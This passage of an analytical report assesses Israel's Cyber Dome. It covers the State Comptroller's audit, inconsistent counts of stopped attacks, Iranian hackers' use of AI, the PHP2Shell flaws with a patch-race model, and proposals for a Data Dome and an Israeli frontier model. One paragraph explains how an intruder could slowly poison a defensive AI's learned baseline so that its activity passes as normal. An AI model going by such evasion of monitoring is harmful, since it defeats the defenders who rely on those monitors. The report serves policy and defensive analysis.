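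The November 2024 text would have imposed both duties in Israel, defined which organisations count as vital, and provided for penalties. But an organisation under attack might still have had to report separately to the Directorate, its sectoral unit and the privacy authority. In 2026 the government published the draft that Gornitzky and the Israel Democracy Institute reviewed. It was still a proposal, and such a draft normally needs approval from a committee of ministers and then three votes in the Knesset.

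A duty to report attacks may matter more to the Cyber Dome than the power to issue orders. The comptroller found that state bodies lacked a complete picture of severe attacks on vital organisations because some of these organisations did not have to report them. Better AI cannot fix this if the organisation under attack neither shares its data nor reports the attack.

### Counting the attacks stopped

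The Directorate has given several totals for the attacks it stopped. The Algemeiner's *Israel National Cyber Directorate Announces National ‘Cyber-Dome’* (2022), which covered Portnoy's speech launching the project, reported some 1,500 in the past year. The Directorate later claimed over 1,000 for 2022, and in May 2024 AFP reported about 800 since the start of the war.

The first figure cannot be a result of the Dome, because it covers the year before Portnoy announced it. It also overlaps with the second by about six months. The three totals average about 125, 85 and 115 attacks a month. They probably use different definitions, because otherwise the Directorate would have stopped fewer attacks a month during the war than in the year to June 2022, even though it says that attacks rose sharply.

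The second total, of over 1,000, may count incidents that could have become serious rather than blocked attacks. It probably comes from the Directorate's figure, cited by the State Comptroller of Israel, of 1,044 incidents "with potential for significant damage" in 2022. In some of these, the attackers may already have been inside a network.

The wartime figures are also hard to reconcile with those for 2022. The Directorate told the comptroller that such incidents occurred at 2.5 times the normal rate between 7 October 2023 and April 2024. If the normal rate was the 2022 average, that would mean nearly 1,500 incidents, but the comptroller refers to "hundreds". Either the Directorate used a much lower baseline or it changed what it counted.

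The auditors asked for the Directorate's investigations of incidents with significant damage potential in 2023 and 2024, and received six. The Directorate replied that senior staff review every significant incident, but that it investigates in depth only when there is a professional need, such as in complex or unusual cases. This is reasonable given the workload, but the auditors also found that its records of hundreds of wartime incidents lacked information essential for learning from them. One sectoral unit said that the Directorate's published number of significant incidents in its sector did not match the unit's own information.

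Even a consistent total would not isolate the Dome's effect. An attack might fail because of a bank's own security team, a software update, an intelligence tip or a mistake by the hacker. Of the published counts, the 97 attempts that CyberShield helped to stop are the most useful, because they at least relate to a known part of the system. A better measure would compare how long intruders went unnoticed, and how much damage they did, at similar organisations inside and outside CyberShield.

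Portnoy's broadest claim, that no attack had stopped the country from functioning, has better support than the totals. The Directorate and the Shin Bet told the comptroller that no cyberattack had significantly harmed the economy between the start of the war and June 2025, and the comptroller repeated this as a finding. A long shutdown of the power grid or the banks would also have been hard to hide.

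Still, it is an easy standard to meet, and it suits some kinds of attack better than others. Early in the war, hackers mainly tried to influence opinion and block access to websites. They then moved on to destroying data, and in 2024 they focused on collecting information about people and processes in Israel. Spying can fully succeed without disrupting anything, and it may go unnoticed for a long time. The comptroller cites a worldwide average of 194 days in 2024 before defenders found an intruder.

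Hackers stole personal data from hospitals in Haifa and Safed during the war, AFP reported. Ziv, the hospital whose attackers Portnoy named in his April 2024 speech, is in Safed. The breaches did not stop the country from functioning, but backups cannot undo the loss of patients' privacy. The damage AFP reported was stolen data, which suggests less disruption than the ransomware attack on Hillel Yaffe hospital in 2021, before the Dome. However, three hospitals are too few to show that defences had improved.

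### The State Comptroller's audit

The State Comptroller of Israel published the fullest independent review of Israel's civilian cyber defences in June 2026. Auditors began work in February 2023, widened the audit when the war broke out, and continued until August 2024. They made further checks on some subjects between November 2024 and June 2025, so most of the findings were at least a year old on publication. A Knesset subcommittee withheld parts of the report for security reasons. The findings described here cover the country's defences in general rather than the Cyber Dome specifically, but many concern things the Cyber Dome needs in order to work.

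The audit included a survey of 21 important organisations, including ministries, universities, local authorities and sensitive bodies under the Directorate's guidance. They answered about 110 questions, mostly in September 2023, just before the war, and supplied supporting documents. The auditors then met 11 of them to examine the answers in depth, and analysed security alerts from September to November 2023. Eighteen of the 21 had gaps in their analysis of threats and risks, and 20 had at least one gap in their plans for handling an attack. Two had no system for monitoring attacks, though both said they corrected this after the audit.

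In January 2026 the Directorate objected that the 21 were not a representative sample, that they differed greatly in their work and legal duties, and that the auditors had ignored compensating measures, which are other protections an organisation uses to make up for a missing one. The comptroller rejected the objection. He said the survey used accepted standards and covered a range of sectors, and that both it and the Directorate's own 2023 survey of vital organisations had left out compensating measures in order to judge everyone alike. He asked readers to treat the results as a general indication of preparedness, not a test of compliance.

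The Directorate was right that the sample was not representative, as the comptroller himself said. The 86% figure for poor risk analysis therefore applies only to the organisations sampled and can't be extended to all of Israel's important organisations. But the objection does not affect the findings about the Directorate's own work, which rest on its documents and on interviews with its staff and the sectoral units.

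The most serious of these problems is that the Directorate did not know how well defended the country was. The government had told it in 2015 to monitor this continuously, but before the war it had never measured the sectors' defences in a consistent way. It had prepared a survey by September 2023 but not sent it out. After the war began, it distributed an updated version in which organisations assessed themselves without an independent check. By November 2024 it had results for only some sectors, and it missed its target of finishing by the end of that year. The Directorate said that finishing depended on organisations choosing to answer, and that the response rate was high for a survey of this kind. One sectoral unit reported that its organisations had not cooperated, though it had current data of its own to share. Without this baseline, the Directorate will struggle to show that the Dome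 has improved the country's defences.

The Directorate had also stopped sending required reports to the political leadership, and sent none from 2020 to June 2025. A 2002 decision requires its head to report to the government or a ministerial committee every six months on the defence of the state's computer systems, including critical infrastructure. The steering committee for critical infrastructure, which the Directorate's head chairs, did not meet in 2021, or between June 2023 and December 2024, a period that included the first 14 months of the war. The Directorate pointed to its regular contact with the prime minister's office, including a weekly written report to the military secretary. Ministers also bear some of the blame, as the security cabinet held only one meeting devoted to cyber defence, in 2018, in the decade before the war and up to June 2025.

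Coordination, one of the Dome's main purposes, was also weak. To protect its sources, the Directorate sometimes disguised intelligence so heavily that the sectoral units could not act on it. In several cases it warned an organisation and told it what to do without involving the sectoral unit responsible. One unit said this could leave organisations unsure whose instructions to follow, a problem that could grow as the Directorate sends more direct warnings. The Directorate began regular meetings with the heads of the units in May 2024, during the audit, and one sector later reported that cooperation had improved. In November 2024 Israel held a tabletop exercise, its first national cyber exercise in six years, but no ministers took part.

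Portnoy's private assessments were much bleaker than his speeches. In March 2023, less than two months after telling Cybertech that the Cyber Dome was becoming a reality, he wrote to the intelligence minister that the economy's defences were inadequate, mainly because organisations had not taken the risk seriously. He repeated the warning in October 2024, reporting a dramatic increase in the threat and saying that the country's cyber defences were still not good enough. He also quoted a Hebrew proverb that strength does not last forever. CyberShield started operating that year, but he evidently did not think the first parts of the Dome had solved the problem.

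## Whether AI defence can keep pace with AI-enabled attack

In his 2025 exit interview with The Jerusalem Post, Portnoy said that closing known gaps was not enough to defend Israel, because defenders also had to keep up with a "technological race" in which AI helps both sides improve. He did not consider Iran a true cyber power, although he said it had doubled its spending on cyber weapons in 18 months and its intelligence ministry and Revolutionary Guards now worked together smoothly. He said Russia had given Iran some training but no zero-days, which are attacks that use flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

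AI weakens that reassurance, because a country with a capable enough model can look for unknown flaws itself. It also weakens Atzaba's argument to AFP in 2024 that good technology matters more than the number of hackers. Iran has a much larger population than Israel and trains students and soldiers in cyber skills, as the Israeli researcher Chuck Freilich noted in the same article. So even if Atzaba is right, Israel has the advantage only while it has the better technology.

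### Iran's use of AI

Karadi gave his warning at Cyber Week on 10 November 2026. Israel National News quoted him as saying that Iran was developing a new offensive capability with AI that could harm the whole world. In Ynet's version, Iran was only trying to obtain such a capability. Neither report includes any evidence for the claim.

Karadi also said attackers would have the advantage until Israel built AI into its national defences. An attacker can pick one model, one target and a convenient moment, while defenders have to protect many organisations at all times against attacks that use many different models. He added that Israel could lose without any single decisive attack if it recovered more slowly than hackers struck. If he is right, recovery times matter at least as much as the number of attacks stopped, which the Directorate tends to publish.

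The best public evidence on Iran appeared three weeks later in Sabin's *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (2026), which covers a government-backed group called CyberAv3ngers, or GreenJuliett. In October 2024, OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts that Iranian hackers were using to study industrial equipment and write attack scripts. Two years later, the security company Recorded Future found signs that the group had set up a tool for using many AI models through one interface. It also saw traffic between servers that probably belong to the group and servers hosting Anthropic's Claude. This suggests that the group now uses AI routinely, though the traffic does not show what the hackers asked for or whether the answers helped.

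Recorded Future thinks the group or an affiliate was probably behind two recent waves of attacks on European industrial systems. The first disrupted refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets in October 2026. But the company has not tied the group's servers to the refrigeration attacks or established that AI was used in them. An Israeli incident responder told the American broadcaster NPR that AI appeared to be helping Iranian hackers learn quickly how to manipulate such equipment.

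Claroty, a company that protects industrial systems, tested how much AI could help with this kind of research. It had once spent six months studying refrigeration equipment from Danfoss, the brand the hackers attacked. With AI, it reproduced that work in 28 minutes for about $6. However, the test covered only one step in an attack, understanding the equipment, and Claroty already knew what it was looking for. The company also sells protection against the threat it was measuring.

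Banning accounts will not keep AI from Iran for long. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See* describes growing evidence that Iran and its proxies use AI, especially open-weight models. Anyone can download these and run them privately, so the developer cannot see what a hacker does with the model or cut off his access. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI is supercharging Iran's cyber threat, Dream CEO Shalev Hulio warns*, Hulio, whose company sells cyber defence, argues that cheap Chinese AI is already making Iran's attacks more sophisticated. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but Iran can get open-weight models whether or not he is right.

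AI may not be the main reason for the increase in attacks. Sean Tufts of Claroty told Sabin that geopolitics was driving more of the growth in industrial hacking, because Iran, now at war with the United States, had "taken the gloves off". Israel would probably face more attacks in 2026 even if its enemies had no AI.

Karadi said in The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces thousands of cyberattacks as Iran turns to AI* (22 November 2026) that no attack in three years had significantly affected life in Israel, though attackers had hit smaller organisations and individuals. They had also tried to reach industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. He tells his staff every morning that the enemy failed in the past 24 hours but might succeed tomorrow.

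### Who gains more from AI

Few outsiders have assessed the Cyber Dome itself. The MP-IDSA commentary found no definite details of the Dome's tools, the State Comptroller audited Israel's defences in general, and Freilich assessed Iran. Nobody outside the government appears to have published a test of the Dome against AI-enabled attacks. There is more evidence on AI in attack and defence generally, but it can only suggest how well the Dome would work.

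AI gives attackers cheap labour, which lets them work on more targets at once than a human team realistically could. In *Israel built the Iron Dome*, a November 2026 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, Miriam Haart, who ran an AI company, cites a case that Microsoft disclosed in October. A group called Storm-0940 used an AI agent to target more than 2,250 organisations at once, and the agent broke into some of them within three hours.

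The Cyber Dome's pooled data can help against this kind of attack. If an agent uses the same methods on 2,250 organisations, it leaves similar traces at each, and analysts can use the first few cases to protect the rest, but they would have to do so within hours. AI also makes it easy to vary the method for each target, which would make the traces less useful.

Defenders have advantages of their own. A hospital can give a model its network plans, software and settings and let it search openly for weaknesses, while an intruder has to work all this out without setting off an alarm. The hospital can also ask the model to draft a repair and test it on a copy of the system. Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Claude Mythos. The model was so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic first offered it only to selected organisations, so that they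 could repair their systems.

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Finding a flaw is enough for an attacker, but a defender still has to agree on a fix, distribute it and get thousands of people to install it, and much of that work depends on people.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let someone without an account run code on a web server. The case publicly tested both attackers and defenders, and AI was involved from the start.

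*PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that one of the flaws had come up in 2024, during PHP's first outside security audit in several years. The developers knew of no way to use it to run code, and they feared that a repair would break other software, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) recounts that researchers at a firm called Calif then built working attacks with help from AI. AI thus helped prove that a known flaw was dangerous, which finally got people to repair it.

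The PHP developers spent months preparing the release with the largest web hosts, so that the hosts could install the fixes before attackers learned the details. They planned full disclosure for 22 October, but The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026) reported that details leaked on 20 October and the fixes came out the next day. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone who ran PHP to update immediately.

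*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the following day, according to *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Yet officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen a successful attempt. The vice-president of the BSI, Germany's cyber agency, said his staff had expected attackers to move much faster.

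Most of the attack code in circulation worked only in laboratory conditions. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) explains that a standard protection, which randomises where a program keeps its data in memory, defeated most attempts on real servers. Several security companies got further, including one whose researcher said his team had built a working attack in less than a day and another that found a way around the memory protection. Since skilled defenders managed this within days, skilled attackers presumably could too.

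The first confirmed successful attacks were on decoy servers, which researchers set up to attract attackers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity had recorded 35 break-ins on his. He had configured the servers to make an attack easier, so the break-ins show that the danger was real but not that an attack would work everywhere. By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation, and two security companies had withdrawn earlier reports of successful attacks.

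Whittaker credits the early fixes for large hosts, along with luck. The Australian security researcher Troy Hunt (2026) was less sure that the preparations explained it. He pointed out in *Weekly Update 527* that a great many neglected sites never received the fix, and attackers had not overrun those either. The early fixes may have protected many important sites, but the difficulty of the attack better explains why attackers did not overrun the others.

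Later reports do not change the picture much. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) appeared on 4 November under a headline about an attack that "ravages servers", a description that does not fit the other accounts. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same route, in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted.

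In response to the alarm, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. In Karadi's war of attrition this is a problem, because an enemy could wear a country down partly through the country's own precautions.

### A race to install the fix

The sooner attackers can exploit a flaw, the more organisations they find still exposed. If a flaw affects 10,000 organisations and the number without the fix halves every seven days, 10,000 × 2^(−t/7) are still exposed after *t* days. An attacker who needs two weeks to build a reliable attack finds 2,500 targets left, while one who uses AI to get ready in a day finds about 9,060.

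To hold the number at 2,500 on day 1, defenders would have to cut the halving time from seven days to 12 hours, so that two halvings fit into 24 hours. They would then be 14 times faster, matching the attacker's speedup. The table adds two variations.

| Situation | Exposed on day 1 | Exposed on day 14 | Halving time needed to reach 2,500 by day 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the fix before disclosure | 9,060 | 2,500 | 12 hours |
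| Half install it before disclosure | 4,530 | 1,250 | 24 hours |
| Nobody has it early, and 3,000 can never install it | 9,340 | 4,750 | Impossible |

Quiet preparation therefore helps a lot, since reaching half of the organisations early doubles the time available for each of the rest. But if 3,000 organisations run software that nobody repairs any more, working faster won't get the number still vulnerable down to 2,500. PHP has this problem too, as Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists no official fix for version 8.1 or earlier.

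Real patching looks slower than in the example. Greig reported that a day after the release, Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about 1 million on fixed ones. About 2.4% therefore had the fix, compared with 9.4% after one day in the example. If the same share of the remaining services were fixed each day, halving the number of vulnerable ones would take about four weeks. However, the first day is a poor guide to later ones. The true share fixed may also be higher, because some suppliers repair software without changing the version number that a scanner sees.

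### What a national warning system can change

The Directorate can do the most in the first hours. During the PHP alarm, someone built a scanner that could identify vulnerable servers remotely, and Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Greig that several groups of attackers probably had target lists ready. The Directorate could use its own scanners to draw up the same kind of list for Israel and contact the servers' owners before the attackers had working code. Meanwhile, the security companies in the TITAN project could block known forms of the attack for their clients.

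It could also try to learn about serious flaws before the public does, and quietly pass the fix to vital organisations. This would move Israel towards the second row of the table. But every additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a leak gives attackers a head start on everyone who hasn't received the fix.

The Directorate cannot tell anyone to patch a zero-day, because no fix exists yet. The Cyber Dome would have to look for unusual behaviour instead, which brings false alarms. Once someone identifies the flaw, however, analysts can search old logs, going back to at least 17 October in the PHP case.

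Even after a prompt warning, an organisation still has to install the fix. Most Israeli organisations are free to ignore the Directorate's warnings, and a firm with one overworked technician may be unable to act on them. If AI finds many more flaws, that technician will have to divide the same limited time among more warnings. The Directorate would then help more by saying which two repairs to make today than by sending 20 alerts.

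The supply of repairs is also limited. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles security reports for PHP's core, and one of them has to read each report and try to reproduce the flaw before giving a verdict. Whittaker notes that reports are rising while the number of contributors stays about the same. Countries that rely on such software could pay for more maintainers, which might protect more Israeli websites for the money than a national dome would.

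Some defences hardly depend on whether defensive AI keeps pace with attackers. Karadi told The Jerusalem Post that any attacker can potentially reach a controller that is exposed to the internet. The owner can often take it off the open internet, and then even an AI that has learned everything about the machine in 28 minutes still needs another way in. The Directorate already uses scanners for this kind of work, finding exposed controllers and telling their owners.

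### Bennett's Data Dome

Naftali Bennett, who had picked Portnoy for the Directorate, called for a broader "Data Dome" at Cyber Week in December 2025. According to The Media Line's *Former Israeli PM Bennett Calls for 'Data Dome'*, he said that AI let attackers scale up almost without limit and made them nearly impossible to trace. He also warned that they could poison the data AI models rely on and flood public debate with invented people. The Data Dome would protect infrastructure, keep AI systems trustworthy and counter online manipulation, and Israel would eventually share it with allies.

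The warning about poisoned data applies to the Cyber Dome itself. If a program learns normal behaviour from network logs, a patient intruder could increase his activity a little each week until the program treated it as ordinary. Pooling data from many organisations would make this harder in some ways, since he would have to distort more of it, but a successful deception could affect all of them.

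The case against the Data Dome is that it combines three tasks that require different skills and legal powers: blocking break-ins, checking a model's training data and identifying fake accounts. Bennett gave no design or budget in the reported speech, and the Directorate had not yet finished the narrower Cyber Dome. Identifying fake accounts is also politically dangerous. Bennett said that in some cases 80–90% of online discourse was fake, and an agency assigned to remove it would have to decide which opinions were genuine. Governments would be tempted to influence those decisions, especially before an election. Protecting AI systems from poisoned data is the most useful part of the proposal, and the Directorate could take it on without the rest.

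### An Israeli frontier model

Haart wants the 2027 state budget to fund an Israeli frontier model that could compete with the most capable general AI systems. She compares it with Iron Dome, which Israel assigned to the Israeli company Rafael in 2007 and was using by 2011. Her main evidence is that Karadi wanted Claude Mythos to scan government systems but had not obtained it when an interviewer asked. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, also argued at Cyber Week in November 2026 that a country running its water, energy and hospitals on someone else's AI would lose control of its own affairs.

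Dependence on foreign suppliers is a risk. An American company or the US government could delay access during a crisis, and Israel might not want to send sensitive network data to a model abroad. However, Karadi said he still hoped to get Mythos, so the episode shows a delay rather than a final refusal.

The obvious objection is cost, and Haart herself says a frontier model usually costs billions of dollars. Israel would have to keep paying, because a model that is excellent one year may be mediocre the next. The comparison with Iron Dome is weakest here, since rockets change much more slowly than AI. Haart points to Israel's part in designing Nvidia's chips as a head start, but helping an American company design chips does not guarantee Israel a supply of them.

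Israel has cheaper ways to reduce the risk. It could negotiate early access with several developers and run open-weight models on its own computers for the most sensitive work. The open-weight models would probably be weaker than the best American systems, but nobody could switch them off, and the logs would stay in Israel. An Israeli frontier model would offer the same protection and find more flaws, but the organisations that own the vulnerable machines would still have to repair them.
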